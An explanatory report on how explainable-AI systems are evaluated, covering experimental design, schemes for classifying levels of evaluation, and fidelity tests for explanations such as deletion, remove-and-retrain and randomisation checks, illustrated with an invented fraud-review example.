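# Evaluating explainable AI: single explanations, single concepts and whole systems

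## What an explainable AI system contains and how it is tested

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research on AI systems that explain to people how they arrive at their outputs. Banks, hospitals and insurers use predictive models whose inner workings nobody can follow by inspection. Researchers hope that explanations will help a doctor notice a bad recommendation, or show a lender that a credit model treats some applicants unfairly. Some researchers use the term for a set of machine-learning techniques, others for any system whose workings a particular audience finds easy to understand. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (Mangold, Zietz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 65 user studies, defines it as AI systems that explain single predictions, or the general functioning of a model, in terms their users understand. An explanation, in this sense, is whatever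 the system shows a person to account for one output or for the model's general behaviour.

### The parts of a system

The predictive model turns inputs into an output, such as the details of a payment into a fraud score. People can read some models directly, such as a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, or a linear formula, which is a list of weights. Nobody can read a deep neural network this way, or a random forest, which pools the votes of hundreds of trees. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, use "interpretable" for models simple enough to read and "explainable" for complex models that come with separate explanations, though many researchers treat the two words as synonyms. Organisations still use complex models because they often predict better.

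For a complex model, separate software usually has to produce the explanation. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, makes many small changes to one input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula indicate which features mattered for the prediction. SHAP, another common method, divides a prediction among the input features by averaging what each one adds across the possible combinations of the others. Explanations of a single output are called local, and descriptions of how the model behaves overall are called global. Other methods, instead of listing features, may show a similar past case or the change to the input that would have altered the output. Because the explaining software is separate from the model, its explanations can be wrong. Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, and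 Mohseni and colleagues count uncertain fidelity among the limitations of add-on explainers.

The same feature weights can appear as a bar chart, as coloured words or as a sentence. Of the 65 studies that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, 49 used text and 43 used graphics, with many using both. The form matters because readers can misread a correct explanation. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) cite research in which people looked at a diagram of a decision tree and wrongly took the feature at the top for the most important one. The diagram was accurate, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. For reasons like this, Sokol and Vogt argue that researchers should test the software that generates an explanation separately from the way an interface presents it.

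Mangold and colleagues also separate the explanation from the core system, which is the model and its interface. A fraud-detection tool without explanations still has a screen showing payments and scores. The core system and the explanation together form the whole system, and testing it requires a user with a task. Users differ in their knowledge of the subject and their knowledge of machine learning, which are easily confused. A fraud analyst may know a great deal about stolen cards and nothing about machine learning, while the reverse may be true of the engineer who built the model. An explanation that helps the engineer find a fault in the model may not help the analyst, who has to decide about a payment in the next minute.

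### An invented example: 100 card payments

In a fictitious example, an analyst judges 100 card payments as fraudulent or legitimate. Working alone, she is right on 70. A model gives each payment a fraud score and advises her to approve or block it, and this advice is right on 80. Below the score, the screen lists the features that most raised it, such as a delivery address far from the billing address, a new customer account and an order placed at four in the morning.

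Real systems look much like this. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) showed professional fraud analysts the six features that contributed most to each score. Features that pushed the score towards fraud appeared in red, and those that pushed it the other way appeared in green.

There are three questions to ask about the list in the invented case:

- Does it describe the model correctly? This is a question about fidelity, and researchers can often study it without the analyst.
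- Does the analyst trust the advice? Trust is her attitude that the system will help her in a situation of uncertainty and risk. It differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of following the advice, whatever her attitude.
- Does she judge more payments correctly? This concerns team performance, the quality of the decisions that she and the model reach together.

The analyst stays at 70 correct if she ignores the advice and reaches 80 if she always follows it. To beat 80, she has to reject some of the 20 wrong recommendations without rejecting too many of the right ones. Suppose that with the score alone she accepts all 80 correct recommendations and catches 5 of the 20 errors, for a total of 85. Adding the list could then change her work in several ways.

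| What happens when the list appears (invented) | Is the list correct? | Trust in the advice | Correct judgements, against 85 without the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasons look sensible, so she stops checking and follows every recommendation | Yes | Rises | 80 |
| The reasons look silly to her, so she ignores the model | Yes | Falls | 70 |
| The list names features the model hardly used, but they prompt her to look again, and she catches 10 errors | No | Unchanged | 90 |

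An accurate list makes her results worse in two of these cases, and an inaccurate list improves them in the other. Trust rises in the case where she makes five fewer correct judgements.

Something similar happens outside invented tables. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a new experiment with the three analysts from the 2021 study. The analysts were sure of their decision 24% of the time when they saw only the model's score, and 36% of the time when they also saw a list from LIME. Their accuracy was 82.2% with the score alone and 83.2% with the list added, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Confidence in one's own decision is not quite the same as trust in a system. Malin Eiband and colleagues measured trust itself, in an experiment reviewed in *Should We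 Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020), and found little difference between real explanations and empty ones.

### Conditions, controls and outcome measures

To find out whether the list helps, researchers compare situations, called conditions, that differ only in the list. The control is the condition that lacks the thing being tested, and the meaning of a difference between conditions depends on which control is used. In the invented example, the analyst gets 70 payments right alone and 85 with the score. If she also gets 85 with the score and the list, comparing that result with her work alone shows a gain of 15, but the whole gain comes from the score. Amarasinghe and colleagues find this flaw in a well-known medical study by Scott Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen. The study compared doctors who had a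 model with explanations against doctors who had neither, so it could not show how much the explanations contributed.

Jesus and colleagues avoided the problem by adding information in stages: the payment data, then the score, then the explanation. The 2022 experiment kept those stages and added two placebo conditions to test whether the content of an explanation matters or whether any list would have the same effect. One placebo listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant features such as the last two digits of an internet address. Analysts were right 82.7% of the time with the random lists and between 80.9% and 83.2% of the time with the three kinds of genuine explanation, so the experiment gives no sign that the content improved their accuracy.

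An outcome measure is the quantity that researchers record and compare across conditions, such as the number of correct judgements, the seconds spent on each payment or the answers to a questionnaire. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers with human evaluations, groups the papers by what they measured: trust, understanding, usability, or the joint performance of person and AI. Sperrle and colleagues note whether researchers varied, measured or fixed each factor in a study. Of the 21 comparative studies they examined, 15 looked at how trustworthy people found the model, and only two varied the fidelity of the explanation.

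Chance can also produce a difference. If an analyst is right about 82% of the time under both conditions, two batches of 100 payments will differ by five or more correct answers in roughly four comparisons out of ten. The increase from 80 to 85 in the invented example would therefore be very weak evidence if it came from one analyst and one batch per condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 payments for each condition, compared with 200 or 300 in the earlier experiment.

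### Confounds and the two basic designs

A confound is any difference between the conditions, other than the one being tested, that could have caused the result. If experienced analysts get the list and trainees do not, experience is a confound. The order of the conditions is also a confound if the list always comes last, because everyone has had practice by then.

The order of presentation is a confound in the 2022 fraud experiment, as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out. Among the explanations, the analysts saw lists from a version of SHAP first and the placebo lists, which were random, last. They spent 67 seconds on a payment with the SHAP lists and 56 seconds with the placebo lists. Genuine explanations may take longer to read, but the analysts may equally have learned to ignore the lists by the end, which is the interpretation the researchers prefer. Order is a weaker objection to their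 finding on confidence. Confidence was higher with the genuine lists than with the score alone but fell back with the placebo lists, and growing familiarity with the task would not make it fall.

In a between-subject design, researchers randomly assign each participant to a single condition. One group of analysts would see the list and another would not. Working under one condition can't affect a participant's performance under another, but analysts differ in skill, and it takes many of them for those differences to even out. In a within-subject design, every participant works under all the conditions, so each analyst is compared with herself. This suits small groups like the one in the 2022 experiment, where the company had only three analysts with the right expertise and all three took part. However, practice, tiredness and the order of the conditions can affect the outcome, as *A Retrieval-Augmented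 Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026), a study of a teaching tool, acknowledges about its own within-subject experiment.

The usual remedy is counterbalancing, which means giving different participants different orders. *PrivacyMotiv* (2025), a study of a tool that helps designers find privacy problems in apps, used four groups, and its scheme carries over to the fraud example. The analyst would remember a payment she had already judged, so the 100 payments become two sets of 50:

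- Group 1 judges set A without the list, then set B with it.
- Group 2 judges set A with the list, then set B without it.
- Group 3 judges set B without the list, then set A with it.
- Group 4 judges set B with the list, then set A without it.

Each condition now comes first as often as second, and each set of payments appears equally often with and without the list. But an analyst who has learned from the lists what the model relies on will still know it after the lists are removed. If researchers expect much of this learning, separate groups of analysts are safer.

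### Construct validity and ecological validity

An experiment with good controls and no obvious confound can still measure the wrong thing. A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns in particular against narrow stand-ins for that concept that are easy to score.

Counting correct fraud judgements treats every mistake as equal. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead calculated the share of possible revenue that the shop lost through wrong decisions. After consulting the analysts, they counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value. A wrongly blocked customer may pay with another card or come back later, and under their assumptions the expected loss is 0.8 times the value. Suppose two analysts each get 85 of 100 payments right, and every payment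 is for $100. The first analyst's 15 errors would cost $4,500 if they were all missed frauds, while the second's would cost $1,200 if they were all wrongly blocked customers.

In the real experiment, the result depended on the measure. Adding the model's score to the raw data raised accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2%, a statistically significant gain, but the fall in the share of revenue lost, from 9.5% to 8.9%, was not significant. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because about 15% of the payments were fraudulent. An analyst who approved every payment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than the professionals were under any of the seven conditions.

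A result has ecological validity if it holds in real use. The 2021 experiment had real analysts, real payments and a model that was already in service, but Jesus and colleagues selected the payments so that half were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline. In the company's actual review queue, 15% of payments were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a payment to a senior colleague when in doubt. The 2022 experiment restored both the real fraud rate and the option to pass payments on. When the analysts saw the model's score, their accuracy fell from 62% to 51% in the first experiment but rose in the second. Several things changed between the two experiments, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the fraud rate, but a company that had read only the first might have switched off a useful score.

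Even the more realistic experiment differed from the analysts' normal work. One analyst found it much less stressful than live reviewing because there were fewer payments to review in the time available. The analysts also didn't get the regular feedback on mistakes that they would have had at work, and Amarasinghe and colleagues leave open whether that feedback would have taught the analysts to use the explanations better.

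## How researchers divide evaluation into levels

The level of an evaluation is what researchers judge in it, which can be an explanation, a single concept such as trust or understanding, or the whole system. In the experiments with professional fraud analysts, researchers judged a complete tool by the decisions people made with it. In many studies they judge something smaller, such as the list of reasons alone or the analyst's trust. Researchers have proposed several schemes for classifying evaluations. Most of those below group studies by what is judged. The best-known one groups them by who takes part and what task they do, but some later writers have read it as if it also specified what is judged.

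### Schemes that follow the parts of a system

Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and Lutton (2018), in *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 19 papers on systems in which a person guides an algorithm while it learns, a field that overlaps with explainable AI. Most of the papers evaluated only one aspect of their system, such as the robustness of the algorithm or the quality of the interaction. Boukhelifa and colleagues asked for studies that also examine the parts together.

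They tried this on their own tool, which proposes scatterplots of a dataset, lets the user score them from one to five, and uses the scores to choose the next plots. They logged the algorithm's progress and the user's search at the same time, and found that users with a steady strategy tended to reach a result faster. Running the algorithm without a user, or asking users whether they liked the screen, would not have revealed this. Similarly, if one team checked the fraud model's accuracy on old payments and another surveyed the analysts about the display, neither team would learn whether the analysts catch the model's errors.

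Mohseni and colleagues arrange the parts in nested layers, with the system's goals on the outside, the interface in the middle and the algorithm at the centre. They pair each design step with a way of evaluating it. For the fraud tool, the outer goal might be to lose less money through wrong decisions. For the interface, researchers would ask whether the analyst reads the list of reasons correctly, and for the algorithm, whether the list matches what the model computed. An explanation that succeeds at the centre can still fail further out, as with the accurate decision-tree diagram that people misread.

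The goals also depend on the user. Mohseni and colleagues distinguish AI novices, who know little about machine learning, from data experts, who use it for analysis and decisions, and AI experts, who build the models. According to Mangold and colleagues' summary, the scheme matches novices with measures such as trust and satisfaction, and both kinds of expert with technical measures such as fidelity. The fraud analyst fits two of these groups, since she uses machine learning to make decisions but may not know how it works. Researchers would probably give her a trust questionnaire if they classed her as a novice, but might not if they classed her as a data expert.

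Kim, Maathuis and Sent (2024), in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, separate the quality of an explanation from what it contributes to the user's experience of the system. In 73 papers, which reported 77 user studies, they found 30 properties that researchers had measured with users. They divide each side in two:

- **Quality before use** covers what developers can check without users, such as whether the list matches the model.
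- **Quality in context** has 11 properties, including whether the analyst finds the list understandable, sufficient and useful.
- **Contribution to the interaction** has 17, including whether the list raises her trust in the tool or makes the work less tiring to think through.
- **Contribution to performance** has two: whether she judges more payments correctly, and whether she discovers anything new.

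An explanation can do well when evaluated before use and badly in context. Kim and colleagues describe interviews about two financial systems, one for approving credit and one for detecting fraudulent claims. Both gave non-technical specialists a score and a list of the most important features. The fraud specialists found the list insufficient because it gave factors separately, whereas they recognise fraud by combining factors into a plausible story. Nobody in credit approval mentioned this problem, probably because approving credit already involves checking factors one by one. A developer who compared each list with its model could have found both equally accurate.

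Their counts also suggest that the complaint of 2018 still held. The most common property was trust in the system, which 46 of the 77 studies measured, while 20 measured task performance. The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", so the sample probably overstates how common those two concepts are. Even so, only 19 of the 73 papers looked at performance in any form, and seven covered quality in context, interaction and performance together.

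### The core system, the explanation and the user

Mangold and colleagues built their scheme from what researchers already measure. They searched two databases for papers from 2016 to 2023, kept 65 user studies out of 452 results, and recorded every metric that appeared in at least five of those studies. They then grouped the metrics by whether they concern the core system, the explanation or the user.

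| What the metric concerns | Metrics | A question for the fraud analyst (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Core system: feelings towards it | Trust, satisfaction | Do you think the fraud scores are accurate? |
| Core system: thinking | Understandability, mental model, task load | Can you describe how the tool arrives at a score? |
| Core system: usability | Usefulness, ease of use, effectiveness, efficiency, intention to use | Would you go on using the tool? |
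| Core system: interpretability | Transparency | Is it clear how a payment's features affect the advice? |
| Explanation | Explanation usefulness, explanation satisfaction | Does the list help you understand the tool? |
| User | Familiarity with AI, domain expertise, cognitive style, prior trust, behaviour, task performance | How many years have you reviewed payments? |

A "mental model" here is the user's own idea of how the system works. The scheme includes the user because a beginner and a veteran may rate the same tool differently. Of the 65 papers, 35 recorded domain expertise.

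An explanation can help the analyst use the tool, but it can't do the work of reviewing payments. Mangold and colleagues therefore argue that only the system as a whole can solve a real problem, and that researchers should measure all of these dimensions. In practice, researchers measure only a few. They measured trust far more often than most other metrics, but in fewer than a quarter of the papers did they measure whether people intended to use the system again. Mangold and colleagues consider this intention the most direct predictor of actual use.

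All 65 papers tested a system that gave explanations, but only 26 measured how useful the explanations were or how satisfied users were with them, and transparency appeared just seven times. Only one of the 17 questionnaires on usefulness and one of the 15 on satisfaction had been validated, meaning that researchers had checked that it measures what it is meant to measure. Mangold and colleagues warn that users may like a system and perform well with it even if they have no idea how it works, so the explanation could be redundant without anybody noticing.

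The count of 26, however, covers only what people reported about explanations, almost always in questionnaires. A study that compared analysts' accuracy with and without the list, but never asked them about the list, would not be among the 26, although it would be better evidence of the list's value than a satisfaction score. The scheme also omits the completeness and soundness of explanations because too few studies had measured them to meet the threshold of five papers. This is partly why Mangold and colleagues have two metrics for explanations, while Kim and colleagues have 11. Sokol and Vogt's split between software and presentation would divide the explanation further.

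The label "core system" can also mislead. If the list is on the screen when the analyst rates her trust in the tool, her rating reflects both the core system and the explanation. Researchers need a control condition without the list to separate the two.

The schemes also differ in where they place the most practical result, the number of payments the analyst judges correctly. Mangold and colleagues treat it as a fact about the user, while Kim and colleagues treat it as a contribution of the explanation. In the layers of Mohseni and colleagues, it fits best under the goals of the system. The result depends on the user, the explanation and the system, so a study that reports it under one heading still has to state what the other two were.

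### Who takes part, and in what task

The best-known scheme is slightly older than these. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three types of evaluation. (This is Been Kim, a different researcher from the Kim of the 2024 review.)

- **Functionally grounded** evaluation has no participants. Researchers calculate a formal measure that stands in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few features it contains.
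- **Human-grounded** evaluation has people, often lay people, doing a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or work out what would have to change in the input to alter the output.
- **Application-grounded** evaluation takes place within a real application, as when doctors make diagnoses with the system. Experts may also do a shortened or partial version of the task.

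Application-grounded studies give the strongest evidence that a system does its job, but experts are expensive and hard to recruit. Among the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, those with expert users averaged 24 participants, while those with lay people who were not the system's intended users averaged 165. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-grounded tests for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They consider functionally grounded tests most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the formal measure is a good stand-in, but also accept these tests for immature methods and when an experiment on people would be unethical.

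In application-grounded studies, they want researchers to compare the software's explanations with ones written by people. For example, a senior fraud analyst could write a short note on each payment, and a colleague would then judge some payments with the notes and others with the software's lists. If only the notes helped, the problem would be the lists, since the notes would have shown that explanations can help with the task.

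Doshi-Velez and Kim define their types by participants and tasks. They describe even the application-grounded type as a test of "the quality of an explanation", judged by whether it leads to better detection of errors, new facts or less discrimination. Later writers have tied each type to a different object. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language-processing models, connects functionally grounded evaluation with explanations that accurately reflect the model, and human-grounded evaluation with explanations that are useful to people. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decisions, describes application-grounded evaluation as measuring how successful a system is. Together, these readings suggest that the three types correspond to fidelity, usefulness and the success of the system, but not all functionally grounded measures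 assess fidelity. One of the original examples is the number of features in an explanation, and an explanation with few features can still misrepresent the model.

### Crossing the two questions

Both questions apply to every study, so they form a grid. All the entries below are invented tests of the fraud tool.

| What the study judges | No participants | Lay people, simplified task | Fraud analysts, real task |
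|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | Software alters the listed features in old payments and records how far the score moves | Volunteers see two lists for one payment and choose the better one | Analysts decide on a payment, then mark the list as useful or useless |
| One concept: understanding of the model | Researchers count the features in each list and assume that people understand short lists better | Volunteers study some lists, then predict the model's advice on new payments | Analysts predict the model's advice on payments in their own queue before they see it |
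| The whole system | A program with a fixed rule for following advice replaces the analyst, and researchers add up the losses | Students judge 100 simplified payments with the complete tool | Analysts review live payments with the complete tool, and researchers add up the losses |

A study in which analysts mark lists as useful at their own desks is application-grounded, but it evaluates only the lists. If students instead judge simplified payments with the complete tool, the study is human-grounded and evaluates the whole system, though perhaps not as professionals would use it.

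Two of the entries without participants are weak substitutes. Counting features measures understanding only if the assumption about short lists is true. The program that replaces the analyst follows a rule the researchers made up, so its losses show only what would happen if analysts followed it.

The boundaries between the columns are also unclear. Some systems are meant for lay people, so a study with lay participants doesn't necessarily use a simplified task, though people often assume the two go together. Kim and colleagues give the example of social media users testing a fake news detector, and in 18 of their 77 studies the intended users were not professionals. They therefore count a study as application-grounded if the participants are the intended users and the task is real, whether or not anyone involved is an expert.

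The two questions often get similar answers in published work, which may be why writers treat them as one. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Naveed, Stevens and Kern, 2024) sorts studies by purpose. It classes 69% of its sample as "concept-driven", meaning studies of new ideas for explanations, models or interfaces, 24% as research on evaluation methods, and 7% as "domain-driven", meaning studies of a particular application. Participants in the concept-driven studies often did simplified, fictional tasks, while those in the domain-driven studies typically used a working application with built-in explanations instead of judging an explanation by itself.

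The match is far from perfect, though. Of the 73 papers that Kim and colleagues counted, 36 used a real task and the intended users, but only 19 of the 73 measured performance. In at least 17 of those 36, then, researchers watched real users do a real task without measuring how well they did it. The label "application-grounded" on one of these papers therefore doesn't mean that researchers tested whether the system improved people's work.

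### Trust in a list, a model or a tool

Knowing which concept a study measures is not enough to tell its level either. Six of the 11 properties that Kim and colleagues list for explanations are also in their list for systems: satisfaction, understanding, usefulness, trust, ease of understanding and ease of use. A study of trust could therefore evaluate an explanation or a system.

The fraud analyst can view each part of the tool differently. Suppose the list shows her that the model gives great weight to the hour of an order. She believes the list but stops believing the model, because she knows that many honest customers work night shifts. Another analyst has seen the model give the right advice on 80 of the last 100 payments and trusts it, but finds the lists irrelevant. A third doubts both the model and the lists but trusts the tool as a whole, because it lets her pass a difficult payment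 to a senior colleague before any harm is done. A single question about trust would miss these differences, and the first analyst's answer might even count against an explanation that had done its job.

Trusting an explanation is also a poor reason to trust the model. In their editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) point out that an explanation may persuade people while providing little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

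Questionnaires can unintentionally mix the objects being evaluated. The original explanation satisfaction scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues has nine items. Some are about the explanation, while others are about whether the user understands the system or finds it transparent. Four of the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed used the scale, but none used it in its original form. Two kept eight items and another kept five, so the balance between items about the explanation and items about the system could differ between studies that named the same scale.

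Records of behaviour are similarly hard to interpret. Some researchers measure trust by how often people agree with the AI's recommendation, though strictly this measures reliance. An analyst who blocks a payment on the tool's advice may have followed the score, the list or both.

Researchers can avoid much of this by naming what is being rated in the question and stating separately what they varied. If two groups of analysts see the same fraud scores with different lists, and both rate how much they trust the scores, their ratings measure trust in the model. Any reliable difference between the groups is an effect of the lists.

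## Testing an explanation on its own

Researchers who judge only the explanation mostly want to measure its fidelity, but they usually have no correct answer to compare it with. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that if researchers knew which features a model relied on, they wouldn't need software to estimate this. Most tests are therefore indirect. Researchers change the input, the model or the training data, and check whether the result fits the explanation.

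### Deletion

A common test is to remove the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. For a payment x with fraud score f(x), it has four steps:

1. Take the k features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Remove them from the payment and run the model again.
3. Record the fall, f(x) − f(x without those features).
4. Repeat with k features picked at random, and compare the two falls.

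Suppose the model scores a payment at 0.90, and the explanation lists the distant delivery address, the new account and the early hour. Removing these three features lowers the score to 0.35, while removing three random features lowers it only to 0.80. The listed features seem to matter much more to this score than the random ones. The comparison is needed because some models' scores change sharply when any three features are removed. A random draw can also include an important feature by chance, so researchers should average over several draws and repeat the test on many payments.

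This result is about the three features as a group, so the list could still have them in the wrong order. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes two variants that check the ranking. In single deletion, researchers remove one feature at a time and check whether the score falls in proportion to the importance the explanation gives that feature. In incremental deletion, they remove the top feature, then the top two, and so on, and plot the score, which drops steeply early on if the ranking is good. Single deletion can miss features that overlap. If "new account" and "no earlier orders" give the model the same information, removing either one alone may not change the score, even though the model relies on both.

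A more serious problem is that deletion can create unrealistic payments. The fraud model needs a value in every field, so "removing" a feature usually means replacing its value with a neutral one, such as the average. Suppose the software replaces the age of the new account with the average of three years but leaves the number of earlier orders at zero. Few real payments look like this, and the model may score them erratically because it never learned from any. Some of the fall of 0.55 could then occur because the altered payment is odd. Comparing this fall with the one from random deletion helps only if random deletion produces equally odd payments.

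Hooker and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. Their image classifier was right on 76.68% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained a new classifier on pictures altered in the same way, and it reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was still in the pictures, but the original classifier couldn't use it because it hadn't been trained on pictures like these.

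### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues turned this retraining into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They used an explanation method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked fraction with a constant value, and trained a new model from scratch on the altered images. A better ranking should make the new model less accurate. For the fraud tool, researchers would blank out the top-ranked features in every past payment, train a new fraud model on the remaining data, and measure how much worse it was than the original.

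"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and deliberately ranked the 12 uninformative features above them. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as the top-ranked features were removed, which made a useless ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 uninformative features had been removed.

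Three basic explanation methods did worse than a random choice of pixels on three collections of photographs. One was the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an explanation, did far better than random.

However, ROAR doesn't test the model that the explanation was about. Suppose the fraud model relies on the distance to the delivery address, and the list correctly includes it. After researchers remove the distance, the new model may learn to use the postcode instead and remain just as accurate, so a correct list would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature has been removed, so they measured it at several levels of removal.

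ROAR scores can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps that explanation methods had produced. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant of the test, in 78 of 81. The probable reason is that blurring changes the shape of what gets removed. Song and colleagues also removed half of each bird photograph at random, without using the model. A retrained classifier was still right 71% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% of the time when they formed one rectangle, which can hide a whole bird.

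This casts some doubt on the earlier ranking of methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two top-ranked methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, so part of their lead may come from the shape of the removed regions. A payment's features have no spatial layout, so this bias is mainly a problem for images.

### Randomisation checks

Another approach is to damage the model and see whether the explanation changes. If someone scrambled the fraud model's weights and the software still gave the delivery address as the reason, the list could hardly describe what the model had learned.

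Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made it standard to test whether saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model, change when the model or its training labels are randomised. In one check, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the new maps with the originals. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a model to memorise them. The model matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If its maps look the same as those from a model trained on the correct labels, they can't be explaining the link between images and their correct labels.

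Plain gradients passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM both failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model. People had found such maps convincing because outlines of objects look like sensible reasons for a prediction.

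Some results depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised many layers. But the randomisation almost immediately scrambled the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counted for or against the answer. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a legitimate one.

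Passing these checks proves little by itself, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong. Failing them is also less conclusive than it seemed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed on pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. In a picture of a single bird, a map will probably highlight the bird whatever the model has learned, so the original check may have been unlikely to detect a difference.

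### Stability and known answers

An explanation is stable if similar inputs get similar explanations. Researchers might change a payment from $100.00 to $100.01 and count how many of the top three features remain in the top three. They should first confirm that the fraud score is nearly the same, because a different score would justify a different list. They can also run the explanation software twice on the same payment. LIME can give two different lists because it relies on random changes to the input. But software that printed the same three reasons for every payment would pass both checks, so stability is not evidence of fidelity.

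The most direct test of fidelity requires a model whose reasoning is already known. Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to get one. Researchers can run the explanation software on a readable model, such as a linear formula, as if they couldn't see inside it, and then compare the explanation with the formula. They can also invent a dataset in which only one feature could give the answer. One team generated pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in the colour of one part, then checked whether the explanations pointed to that part. *XAI-Units* (2025) adapts the unit test, a programming method that checks a small piece of software against an expected result.

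With invented data, researchers must still assume that the model learned the intended rule, so Nauta and colleagues recommend reporting the model's accuracy. If the model classifies almost every flower correctly, it has very probably learned to use colour. It is harder to know whether an explanation method that works on the flower model also works on a fraud model with hundreds of overlapping features.

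Comparing an explanation with what an expert expects is a different test, although researchers sometimes treat the expert's answer as ground truth. Suppose the list attributes the model's output to the hour of the order, and the analyst finds this absurd. The analyst's opinion doesn't show whether the software misdescribed the model or the model really relies on the hour because of flawed training data.

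### Twelve properties of an explanation

Fidelity is only one quality an explanation can have. Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers and proposed twelve such qualities, called the Co-12 properties. They grouped these properties by whether each mainly concerns the explanation's content (from correctness to covariate complexity in the table), its presentation (from compactness to confidence) or its user (the rest).

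| Property | What it describes | A question about the fraud list (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | How faithful the explanation is to the model | Did these three features really raise the score? |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers | Do they account for most of the score? |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations | Is the list the same on a second run? |
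| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | Does one extra cent change the list? |
| Contrastivity | How well it distinguishes this outcome from others | Does it show why the advice was "block" instead of "approve"? |
| Covariate complexity | How understandable its features are | Does it mention "new account" or "variable 17"? |
| Compactness | Its size | Are there three reasons or thirty? |
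| Composition | Its format and organisation | Would a sentence be clearer than a chart? |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate information about certainty | Does it show how sure the model is? |
| Context | How relevant it is to the user's needs | Can an analyst use it in the minute she has? |
| Coherence | How well it agrees with existing knowledge | Would an experienced analyst find it plausible? |
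| Controllability | How far the user can influence it | Can she correct it or ask for more detail? |

Nauta and colleagues use "correctness" for what this report calls fidelity. They use "fidelity" for a weaker property, how often an explanation that can itself make predictions gives the same output as the model. They warn against treating this agreement as proof of correctness, because two models can agree on every output but reach them by different reasoning.

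The properties can also conflict. A list of all 200 features in a payment might be complete but would not be compact. A list with one reason is compact and may be correct, but it may leave out most of what produced the score.

Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method between 2014 and 2020, 33% offered only examples that looked reasonable, 58% reported measurements, and 22% included a study with people. Most papers with measurements covered only one or two of the twelve properties. 73 papers covered exactly one, often coherence, which a false but plausible explanation can satisfy.

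### Judgements by people

People have to judge whether a list of reasons is clear, even though software can count the reasons. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides two instruments for this. The goodness checklist is for researchers who didn't build the system, and they use it to judge qualities such as clarity and precision outside any particular use of the explanation. The satisfaction scale is for users who have worked with the system and received its explanations. They rate statements about whether an explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful to their goals. The two instruments have similar content, so they differ mainly in who answers and when.

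The checklist covers only the explanation, while the scale also has items about the system. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as how far users feel they understand the system being explained. That feeling is different from actual understanding, which researchers can test through simulatability, or how well people predict the model's outputs after seeing explanations.

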